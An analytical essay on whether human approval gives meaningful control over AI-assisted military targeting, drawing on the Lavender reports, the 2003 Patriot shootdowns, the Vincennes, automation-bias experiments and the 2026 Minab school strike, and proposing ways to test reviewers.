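Officials usually answer such worries by pointing to the person who approves the strike. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that putting a person at the end of an automated process may provide only the appearance of control. Rules that require a human in the loop typically ignore what that person needs in order to do the job, and how working with a machine changes their behaviour. These rules also draw attention away from earlier steps, such as data preparation, where people may have made the most important choices.

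Meaningful human control is a more demanding idea, used here to mean that the people involved can affect the outcome because they have enough time, information and competence, and the power to refuse. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the term had become central to the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

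Governments have never agreed on a definition of "meaningful human control", and the United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous. Pentagon policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that this judgment is the standard that matters. But "appropriate" is at least as vague as "meaningful", so vagueness seems a weak reason to prefer the American wording. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control.

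### Two conditions for control

The best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control comes from a 2018 paper by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system, by which they mean the people and procedures as well as the software.

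The first condition, called tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons for and against an action. One test is to change a fact that ought to matter. Suppose an army plans to strike a warehouse, and a displaced family moves in the night before. The system is tracking that reason if the family's arrival would lead someone or something in the process to stop the strike. Approval by three officers doesn't satisfy the condition if the strike would go ahead regardless.

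The second condition, tracing, is that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. This can fail even when everyone does their job. For example, the developer may know that the software treats shared phones as evidence of membership in an armed group but know nothing about the strike, while the officer knows about the strike but not how the software treats shared phones. Combining their knowledge on paper doesn't meet the condition, because neither of them understood what was happening.

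Neither condition strictly requires a person to approve each strike. A system could in principle track reasons well without a final approval, and having one doesn't guarantee that it will. An advantage of the account is that it explains why adding an approval button may accomplish nothing. But the conditions are quite abstract. Liu and Xu call meaningful human control more a philosophy of control than a theory that people can directly apply, and an officer can't use it to work out how long to spend on a file.

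### Four tests for an approval

More practical tests come from asking what an approval would have to do for the system to respond to a reason against a strike. In the warehouse example, news of the family has to reach the officer, who has to see why it matters and be able to stop the attack. There also has to be enough time for all of this. Each of these four requirements gives a test.

1. **Time.** The officer must have long enough to examine this particular target. The amount depends on the target, since an isolated radar station needs less thought than an apartment block.
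2. **Independent information.** The officer must have some evidence that did not come through the software's own chain of reasoning. Otherwise the officer can check that the recommendation is consistent with itself, but not that it is true.
3. **Competence.** The officer must know enough about the area, the law and the software to recognise a bad recommendation. This also serves the tracing condition.
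4. **Power to refuse without penalty.** The officer's "no" must actually stop the strike, and saying it must not damage the officer's career.

Doing well on three of the tests doesn't make up for failing the fourth. Suppose evidence against a wrong target reaches the officer 50% of the time, the officer recognises it in 80% of those cases, and then feels able to refuse in 70% of the cases where they recognise it. The approval step would stop only 28% of wrong targets (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7). If the officer never felt able to refuse, the step would stop none, however good the evidence was.

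Passing all four tests doesn't guarantee a good decision. A well-informed officer with plenty of time can still choose badly, or accept a wrong recommendation out of habit, as experiments on over-reliance have found. The tests show only whether the officer had a real chance to decide.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most detailed public account of officers approving AI-generated targets concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that listed people in Gaza as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham published the account in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on what six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him. The Guardian published a report at the same time, but it relied on the same six officers, so it isn't separate confirmation.

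According to Human Rights Watch's summary of the investigation, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike. They often confirmed only that the target was male, although they knew the system made mistakes. One officer described adding no value except as a rubber stamp.

If this account is accurate, reviewers clearly spent too little time on each name for their approvals to count as decisions. At 20 seconds per name, ten reviewers could have gone through all 37,000 names on Lavender's list in less than 21 hours. A lack of staff doesn't fully explain this pace. A hundred reviewers working eight hours a day could have spent half an hour on every name in a little over three weeks, a short time compared with the length of the war.

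The approvals also added little independent information. Checking that a target is male can reveal a few errors, such as when a militant has given his phone to his wife, but it can't distinguish a fighter from his brother or from a man with a similar name. If 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and ten of those belong to women, removing the ten reduces the share of wrong names only from 10% to about 9%.

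According to the +972 investigation, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, an error rate of about 10%. The 90% therefore seems to be the share of flagged people whom the system had labelled correctly, which is the kind of figure a commander needs. If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake.

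The 10% error rate is uncertain. If the sample had 300 names, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7% to 13%, and it may have changed as the war went on and people moved, died or swapped phones. More importantly, affiliation with Hamas doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target, since Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration, so the share of people on the list whom the army could not lawfully attack may have been higher than 10%.

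The other two tests are harder to judge. The reviewers were intelligence officers, so they probably had the skills to assess a suspect, though skill helps little when a reviewer has 20 seconds and almost no evidence. One of them told +972 of constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets. That suggests refusing was difficult, but it doesn't establish that anyone faced consequences for refusing.

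### The denial and the commanders' rules

The Israeli military rejected this account in an April 2024 statement, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts could both be true, because the military described what its rules required and the officers described what they did. The rules may have required an independent examination that many officers didn't carry out. Even if Lavender is a database, it can influence whom an army attacks if it ranks or labels people.

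Neither side has given the public a way to check its account. The 20 seconds, the test of whether a target was male and the 10% error rate all come from anonymous sources, and those six people may have described only particular units or weeks. But they described their own conduct unflatteringly, which makes invention less likely, and the military has a strong interest in denying it. The system may have recorded when each officer opened and approved a file. If so, publishing those times, even without names, would do much to resolve the dispute.

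Later reporting focused on the rules for strikes rather than the software. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on October 7, 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, far more than Israeli forces had usually accepted in earlier wars. The newspaper also relied on many unnamed soldiers and officials, but it reviewed military records too. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after October 7 and said it had continued to follow the law.

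This fits Kahn and colleagues' view that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If so, the commanders made the most important decisions, not the officers who had 20 seconds to approve each target. The commanders decided that a list with a known error rate was good enough to act on, and that a strike on one man was permissible even if it killed many others. An army that gave the same orders to a staff without AI might have killed civilians at a similar rate per strike, although it would probably have found targets more slowly.

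Moving the decision up to the commanders doesn't make it a sound one. A general can set an overall limit on civilian deaths, but can't judge in advance whether 20 deaths would be excessive in a particular strike, because killing a junior fighter brings much less military advantage than killing a senior enemy commander. If a subordinate officer treats the limit as permission, nobody judges whether that attack is proportionate.

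### How many minutes each target can get

The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign in Iran. Just Security questions how much scrutiny staff could realistically have given each one in that time.

The number of reviewers on duty limits the average time they can spend on each target. Ten reviewers on duty for 24 hours have 14,400 minutes between them (10 × 24 × 60), or at most 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Keeping ten people on duty around the clock takes about 30 people working eight-hour shifts. If two reviewers have to examine every target separately, each has at most 7.2 minutes per target. Giving every target a full hour with one reviewer would require about 42 people on duty at all times.

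This arithmetic doesn't show that American officers spent 14 minutes on each target. The number of reviewers is not public. More importantly, analysts had been preparing many of these targets for years before the war, so most of the work may have been finished before the 24 hours began. If 500 of the 1,000 targets needed only a five-minute check for recent changes, ten reviewers would have had almost 24 minutes for each of the other 500.

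The calculation is more useful for planning. A commander who knows how many reviewers are on duty, and how long a proper review of a new target takes, can work out how many new targets the staff can properly review in a day. If the software recommends more than that, the commander can add reviewers, postpone some strikes or accept weaker reviews. If no one makes that choice, reviews will usually become weaker, because the deadline still limits the time available.

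Speed elsewhere in the process can make this worse. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress in May 2026 that AI had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. Some of that time was probably wasted on waiting for emails and reformatting slides. But a delay can also give a new report time to arrive or a doubtful analyst time to raise a concern. A force that removes the delay should put a deliberate check in its place.

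### What Congress heard

At a hearing on September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but can't advance bills, hosted the hearing. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

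The testimony matters because it challenged the Pentagon's standard assurance in front of legislators, but it is limited evidence of what happens in American command centres. None of the five witnesses represented the units that use Maven, and two came from groups that campaign for restrictions on military AI. The commission also entered the +972 article on Lavender into its record, so the hearing shouldn't count as independent support for that article's claims.

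A bill introduced in the House two months earlier would put requirements for human oversight into federal law and make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

That is essentially the test of independent information, and it would probably have ruled out the reported checks on Lavender. However, "not AI" does not mean "independent". A database entry that an analyst typed in is not AI, but it isn't a second source if the software also used it. A new drone image labelled by a different program does involve AI, but it could still expose an error in that entry. The rule would work better if it required a second source that could be right when the first was wrong.

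### When a quick approval is sound

Military officers can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that commanders have always given quick approvals because their staffs did the slow work beforehand. A hospital director who approves an operation in a minute isn't careless if the surgeons have spent a week on the case. When staff have done that work, the time one officer spends on the final approval is a poor measure of how much human judgment went into a strike.

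In principle, a quick approval can be a good decision if it rests on careful earlier work, and the theory of meaningful human control supports this. Bode describes a life-cycle approach, in which many people exercise control at different stages, from developing and testing a system to evaluating its use. The theory's tracking condition also applies to the whole process, not just to the last person in it. For example, if analysts studied a radar station for six months and looked at a new image of it this morning, a one-minute approval can be a good decision.

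Whether the reply works in a given case depends on what the earlier work covered. An analyst may have established that a building is an enemy headquarters without considering who lives next door. The approving officer should be able to find out who answered each legal question, when, and on what evidence. Without a record of this, the analyst may assume that the commander will check for civilians, while the commander assumes that the analyst already has.

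The earlier work must also still be accurate. Preparing a target years in advance allows careful study but leaves time for the facts to change, as apparently happened with the school in Minab. The number of civilians nearby can change within an hour, so nobody can complete the proportionality judgement months ahead. A quick approval is therefore safest when the officer only has to determine what has changed since the last full review and has new evidence for doing so.

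Lavender fails on this point, and more preparation of the same kind would not have fixed it. The careful work that the officers described was checking a sample of names. The check gave some support to the claim that about 90% of the list was right, but it did not cover most of the individuals on it. An officer who knew only that a man was on the list could not tell whether he was wrongly listed. Article 50 requires an attacker to resolve such doubt in the man's favour, and it is difficult to see how that officer could have dispelled it.

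The reply is also weakest for the targets where armies most want speed. A missile launcher that a drone spotted four minutes ago has no file or history of review. The officer may still be right to approve a strike quickly if the launcher is in an open field, where it is easy to recognise and has few people around it. But if the drone sees a truck that might be carrying a launcher through a town, the officer has no earlier work to rely on and must either check the target in the time left or let the truck go.

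## Checking the people who rely on the system

An officer can have enough time, good information and the power to refuse, and still approve a wrong target because the software recommended it. Another might reject a correct recommendation because they distrust computers. A force that depends on human approval therefore needs evidence about its reviewers as well as its software. Accidents and experiments provide some of this evidence, and a force could collect much more by testing its own staff.

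### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a clinic that the software has labelled a weapons store. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the software gave no warning. For example, an officer might let a strike go ahead because no alert appeared when a bus stopped outside the target.

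Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that is more reliable than one's own judgment. It can also lead to civilian deaths, for instance if an officer ignores a correct warning that a building is a school.

A single bad approval doesn't prove automation bias. If a program is right 99% of the time and an officer working alone is right 90% of the time, the officer will make fewer mistakes by following the program, even though it will sometimes be wrong. The officer is biased if they follow it despite a good reason not to, such as a photograph in the file that contradicts it.

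Routine can make people stop looking for such reasons. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes a medical machine that often halted with an unexplained error message and a prompt to "press P to proceed". Operators pressed the key dozens or hundreds of times a day, until doing so no longer worked as a check. One operator restarted the machine several times without knowing that it was giving a patient repeated overdoses. Officers who press an approval button hundreds of times a day could likewise stop checking what they approve.

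### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In 2002 guidance, the US Army told Patriot crews to use the air-defence system's automatic mode by default, so that it would fire unless they stopped it. The Army noted that crews have very little time to decide how to respond to a ballistic missile.

On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery without casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts these three incidents as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

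*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an inside account of the two shootdowns by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, so the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. Commanders then tried to prevent another accident by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before firing.

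The second look failed because of a misunderstanding. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

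The Tornado shootdown is a fairly clear error of commission, since the crew acted on a wrong label. In the F/A-18 case, the officer either didn't know or forgot which mode the batteries were in, so the fatal mistake was about what they would do next. Testing officers only on whether they could spot wrong labels would have missed this weakness.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires an operator's approval to fire, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the 2003 incidents a person approved an engagement against a misidentified aircraft. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

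After the war, a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant through long, uneventful periods. Targeting staff in a busy campaign are rarely bored, but if their software is good, they may encounter wrong recommendations as rarely as those crews encountered emergencies.

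### What happened on the Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, an advanced system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the airliner was flying slowly and climbing, but the crew concluded that it was descending at a fighter jet's speed.

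Researchers often cite this as an example of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The official investigation did find that Aegis had supplied accurate data.

But people can reject a reading only if they have understood it, and Ding gives reasons to doubt that the crew had. The display didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings from different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and moved its old number to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received an accurate altitude for the Navy plane.

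If this is right, the crew were more confused than distrustful, and telling them to trust Aegis more wouldn't have helped. The shootdown is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion and better evidence that a computer's correct reading may never reach the person who needs it.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the Army and Navy used similar technology. The Army favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy had several qualified sailors identify each aircraft and taught them that parts of Aegis could fail. Both services had disasters, so neither general attitude was safe. In some tasks people should not override the machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely.

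### An experiment in nine countries

Accidents show that these errors can happen but not how common they are. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and either 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

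In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and whether it was right. They also varied whether the adviser had gone through "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate rose to 25% among people with a little more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity with AI makes people overconfident in it, while those who know more understand its limits.

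This is plausible, but the figures include changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so a rate of 25% isn't necessarily worse than 16%. The estimate for experts is also shaky, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI fully correctly. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so it may have been sensible for them to take advice.

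### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
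|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted rates matter most for targeting because they estimate what happens when the software is wrong. They account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The 95% confidence intervals were 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians.

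Kahn and colleagues treat the 44–45% as algorithm aversion, but that probably greatly overstates the aversion. The number of trials suggests that they counted every easy round with AI advice, including those where the advice matched the participant's first answer. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, would have had correct advice, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of them. If they were right as often as they were during practice, about 200 of the 229 had nothing to correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The similar figures therefore don't show that the two groups were equally averse to AI.

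It is also unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training helped, but they did not test whether it did. The cadets had also chosen a military career, were much better at the task, and took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar.

The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets' response is a good sign if the description is true, but in the experiment, advisers described this way were no more accurate than the others. An army that exaggerated how well it had tested its software might mislead the officers who pay most attention to testing.

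The experiment is much less informative about officers in a war. The cadets took about 12 minutes to finish, nobody's life depended on their answers, and no superior was waiting. They also had no time to get used to a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An officer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row may therefore be easier to mislead than a cadet in a survey. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could never correct an answer without first receiving advice.

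### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

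When the robot disagreed, 135 participants in a laboratory reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and 423 participants online did so 67.3% of the time. Accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Having the robot physically present rather than on a screen made no clear difference, and making it more humanlike had only a small effect.

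These rates are much higher than the cadets' 8.3%, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed. The studies also differed in what participants could check. The cadets could look at the aircraft and the guide, but Holbrook's participants could no longer see the symbol and had only their uncertain memory and the robot's confident answer. An officer who sees a label without the image or report behind it is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

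Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend repeating the work with trained personnel. Following the robot might also have been reasonable for someone who had reason to think it was better at the task. Participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, but nothing in its performance justified the higher rating.

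People may be more sceptical of a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood right and wrong. One found it "useful for intel" but did "not particularly trust it for advice". Targeting software mostly influences officers through factual claims, such as who is in a building, so this scepticism offers limited reassurance. The comments are also participants' own explanations, and people don't always know what changed their minds.

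*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making the same errors as the AI when they later worked alone. A second reviewer who has used the same targeting software for months may therefore repeat its mistakes even without seeing its recommendation.

### What ordinary records can reveal

The easiest way to check reviewers is to record what they do. Software can log how long an officer had a file open, whether they looked at the original report or only the summary, and what they decided. The log could reveal approvals that were too quick to be real decisions, like the 20-second checks that officers described for Lavender. It would also be worrying if an officer spent the same 40 seconds on an isolated radar station as on a crowded apartment block.

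A log can't show what an officer was thinking, since a file may be open while the officer is on the phone. On the Vincennes, a record of the data in Aegis would have suggested that the crew knew the plane was climbing. Investigators also need a record of what was on each person's screen.

A force can also count how often its reviewers override the software, but this number is easy to misread. In the hypothetical military units below, each reviewer handles 1,000 recommendations and rejects ten.

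| Unit | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Valid ones rejected | Override rate | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| Good software, careless reviewers | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| Poor software, careless reviewers | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 90 |

All three units override 1% of the software's recommendations, but one approves 90 times as many wrong targets as another. A low override rate can mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it, and a high rate can mean that reviewers are catching real errors or rejecting good advice. To interpret the rate, the force has to know which recommendations were wrong, which it often can't find out in war.

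A sudden change is more useful. If the rate falls from 6% to 1% in a month when the software hasn't changed, a supervisor should ask whether the targets have become easier or the reviewers are tired.

### Blind reviewers and planted mistakes

A blind reviewer judges the same evidence without seeing the system's recommendation. Suppose an exercise includes 200 wrong targets, divided at random between two equal groups of reviewers. If those who see the recommendations approve 60 of their 100, and blind reviewers approve 25 of theirs, the recommendations probably caused about 35 wrong approvals.

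Reviewers aren't really blind if they know that every file they review came from the software. The organisers should mix in sites that the software did not flag, which also helps to find targets and dangers that both the software and its users have missed. Ideally, some reviewers would never have used the system, given the evidence that people can inherit its errors.

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant wrong recommendations and count how many each reviewer approves. This belongs in training or simulation, because a planted target approved on a real list could be attacked. The mistakes should resemble ones the software makes, such as relying on an outdated database entry, since absurd ones would be too easy to catch.

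Testers can measure other errors in the same way. To measure omission, they can have civilians arrive near a target without an alert from the system and see whether officers notice. To measure aversion, they can include correct but surprising recommendations and count how often officers reject them despite good evidence.

### How many planted cases a test needs

If a reviewer approves a planted mistake with probability e, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing at least one error in n cases is

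1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

At the cadets' error rate of 8.3%, 35 planted cases give a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At the civilians' rate of 18.2%, 15 cases are enough. With 15 cases, a reviewer with the cadets' rate would get a perfect score 27% of the time.

Spotting an error is easier than measuring a reviewer's error rate. In a test of 35 cases, a reviewer with the lower rate makes about three errors on average, and one with the higher rate makes about six. If the force retrained everyone who made five or more errors, it would retrain 16% of the better reviewers and miss 21% of the worse ones. A single test of this size is therefore too crude to decide anyone's career.

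The test measures a whole unit's error rate much more precisely than a single reviewer's. Twenty similar reviewers with 35 cases each provide 700 results. If their true error rate is 8.3%, the test's estimate will usually fall between about 6% and 10%. A commander could use that estimate to decide whether a unit needs more training or whether its approvals need a second check.

Planted mistakes also have to be rare. If one file in 50 contains a planted mistake, a reviewer who handles 30 files a day will take about 58 days to get through 35 of them. With one in five, it takes six days, but the reviewer will quickly learn that the software is often wrong. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that such a reviewer would be more careful than one whose software rarely fails, so the quicker test would make the unit look better than it is.

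### Whether reviewers would learn to beat the checks

People change their behaviour when they know what their superiors are measuring. An officer who must spend a minimum time on each file can simply leave it open, and one who needs to show some overrides can regularly reject a few doubtful targets. Ding describes tests of Aegis in which crews could work out roughly what to expect and when, because threats came only from a predictable area and aircraft left the test area shortly before a threat arrived.

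Testers can make test mistakes harder to predict by varying when and how they appear. It also helps to count both wrong approvals and rejected valid targets, because an officer who rejects everything will reduce the first but increase the second. Anyone who could lose a promotion over one missed mistake has a strong reason to reject too often. Using the results mainly for training rather than punishment would reduce that pressure, though probably not remove it.

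### Whether checking slows urgent work

Most of this monitoring takes little time during a battle. Software keeps the logs automatically, and tests with planted mistakes belong in exercises. Blind review does take staff time, but staff can review just a sample of targets. If a force considers 300 targets a day and gives 5% of them a ten-minute blind review, the reviews take two and a half hours of staff time a day.

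When a target may escape within minutes, someone can do the blind review the next day, using only the evidence available at the time of the original decision. The review comes too late to prevent a mistaken strike, but it still measures how well the reviewers are doing.

Some tasks leave no time for a person to judge each case. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators who supervised the system too closely could not keep up. The useful check then comes earlier, when commanders decide where and when crews may use automatic mode.

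### Faults that no individual test would find

A harder objection to checking reviewers is that they may be doing what their commanders told them to do. Before the 2003 war, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. If the Army had tested them against that standard, the crews who later shot down friendly aircraft would probably have passed.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order about the launchers. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews had followed their training and the Army had ignored warnings. A member of the investigating team later said that Hawley's 1992 paper on the dangers of automation in air defence "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. The system had also had trouble telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones during exercises.

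Investigations can also focus on individuals and overlook organisations that may share responsibility. Ding notes that the 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Kahn and colleagues accept that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not the individual.

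Testers can find some evidence of such faults by comparing which planted mistakes each reviewer misses. Suppose ten reviewers check the same 40 planted mistakes and each approves four. If their errors are independent, about 26 of the 40 will get past at least one reviewer. If all ten approve the same four, the cause is probably something they share, such as a confusing display, a bad rule or an outdated database. Testers who looked only at individual error rates would miss this difference, because each reviewer's rate is 10% in both cases.

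A force can also test the procedure itself. It could give two similar groups the same files, some with planted mistakes, and tell only one group that headquarters expects 100 approvals by evening. If that group approves many more of the mistakes, more training is unlikely to solve the problem. Commanders would have to agree to a test of their own orders, and they may be reluctant.

### What training and design changes have achieved

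There is more advice about reducing automation bias than evidence that any remedy works in targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically and verify the output. Explanations were less dependable, and those that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

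Making people think before they see the advice is a promising approach. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such design features reduced overtrust in AI, though the task was planning healthy meals. Committing to an answer first is not enough by itself, since Holbrook's participants did this and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. But it does create a record of what the officer thought beforehand, so the force can see how often the software leads officers to change a correct judgment.

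There is less evidence that adding more warnings helps. After a series of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, the company updated two million cars in December 2023 with more prominent alerts and extra checks that drivers were paying attention. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, it was unclear how well this worked, and US regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

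After the Vincennes disaster, the Pentagon announced that it would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Modifying the displays made sense if operators had trouble reading them, but the announcement isn't evidence that the changes worked.

Officers may need training in more than how to operate the software. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue that officers who repeatedly defer to AI can lose practical judgment even when its advice is good, so the military should also train them not to over-rely on it. They base this argument on Aristotle's view that people form their character through repeated action, and they don't measure whether officers' judgment has declined.

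Patriot has the longest record of attempts to fix these problems. After 2003 the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, practised situations like the shootdowns, and taught operators how to question the system's identifications. In 2017 Hawley judged that the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong. But the training courses had not become much longer, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events didn't follow the script. The Army also kept moving operators to other jobs before they were fully proficient.

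## Who answers for a wrong strike: the Minab school

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. There is strong evidence that the United States fired the missiles, but it has not accepted responsibility or published its investigation. Most public information about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

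### The morning of the strike

February 28 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. AP reconstructed the morning from video, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached the school, staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools would close, but some pupils were still waiting when the missiles hit.

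The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had belonged to the base until Iran fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade ago. Some pupils had parents who were Guard officers, which doesn't affect the children's civilian status.

AP found that munitions hit at least five buildings in the area but couldn't establish how many hit the school. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission found in September that two munitions hit the school a short time apart, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran doesn't have. The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. If so, the missiles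 hit where they were aimed, and the mistake was in identifying the building.

The United States has officially said little more than that it is investigating. President Trump has at different times blamed Iran, said that "mistakes are made" and said "I don't think it was us". On March 11 the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and two people confirmed this to The Washington Post (2026). AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the UN mission's findings, which are not legally binding.

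### How many people died

Iran's government says 168 people died. Airwars spent months checking identities and was able to name 157 of the dead, of whom 123 were children, all 13 or younger, and 34 were adults, including 26 school staff. It puts the toll between 157 and 168. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that the UN mission counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Some American accounts give 175.

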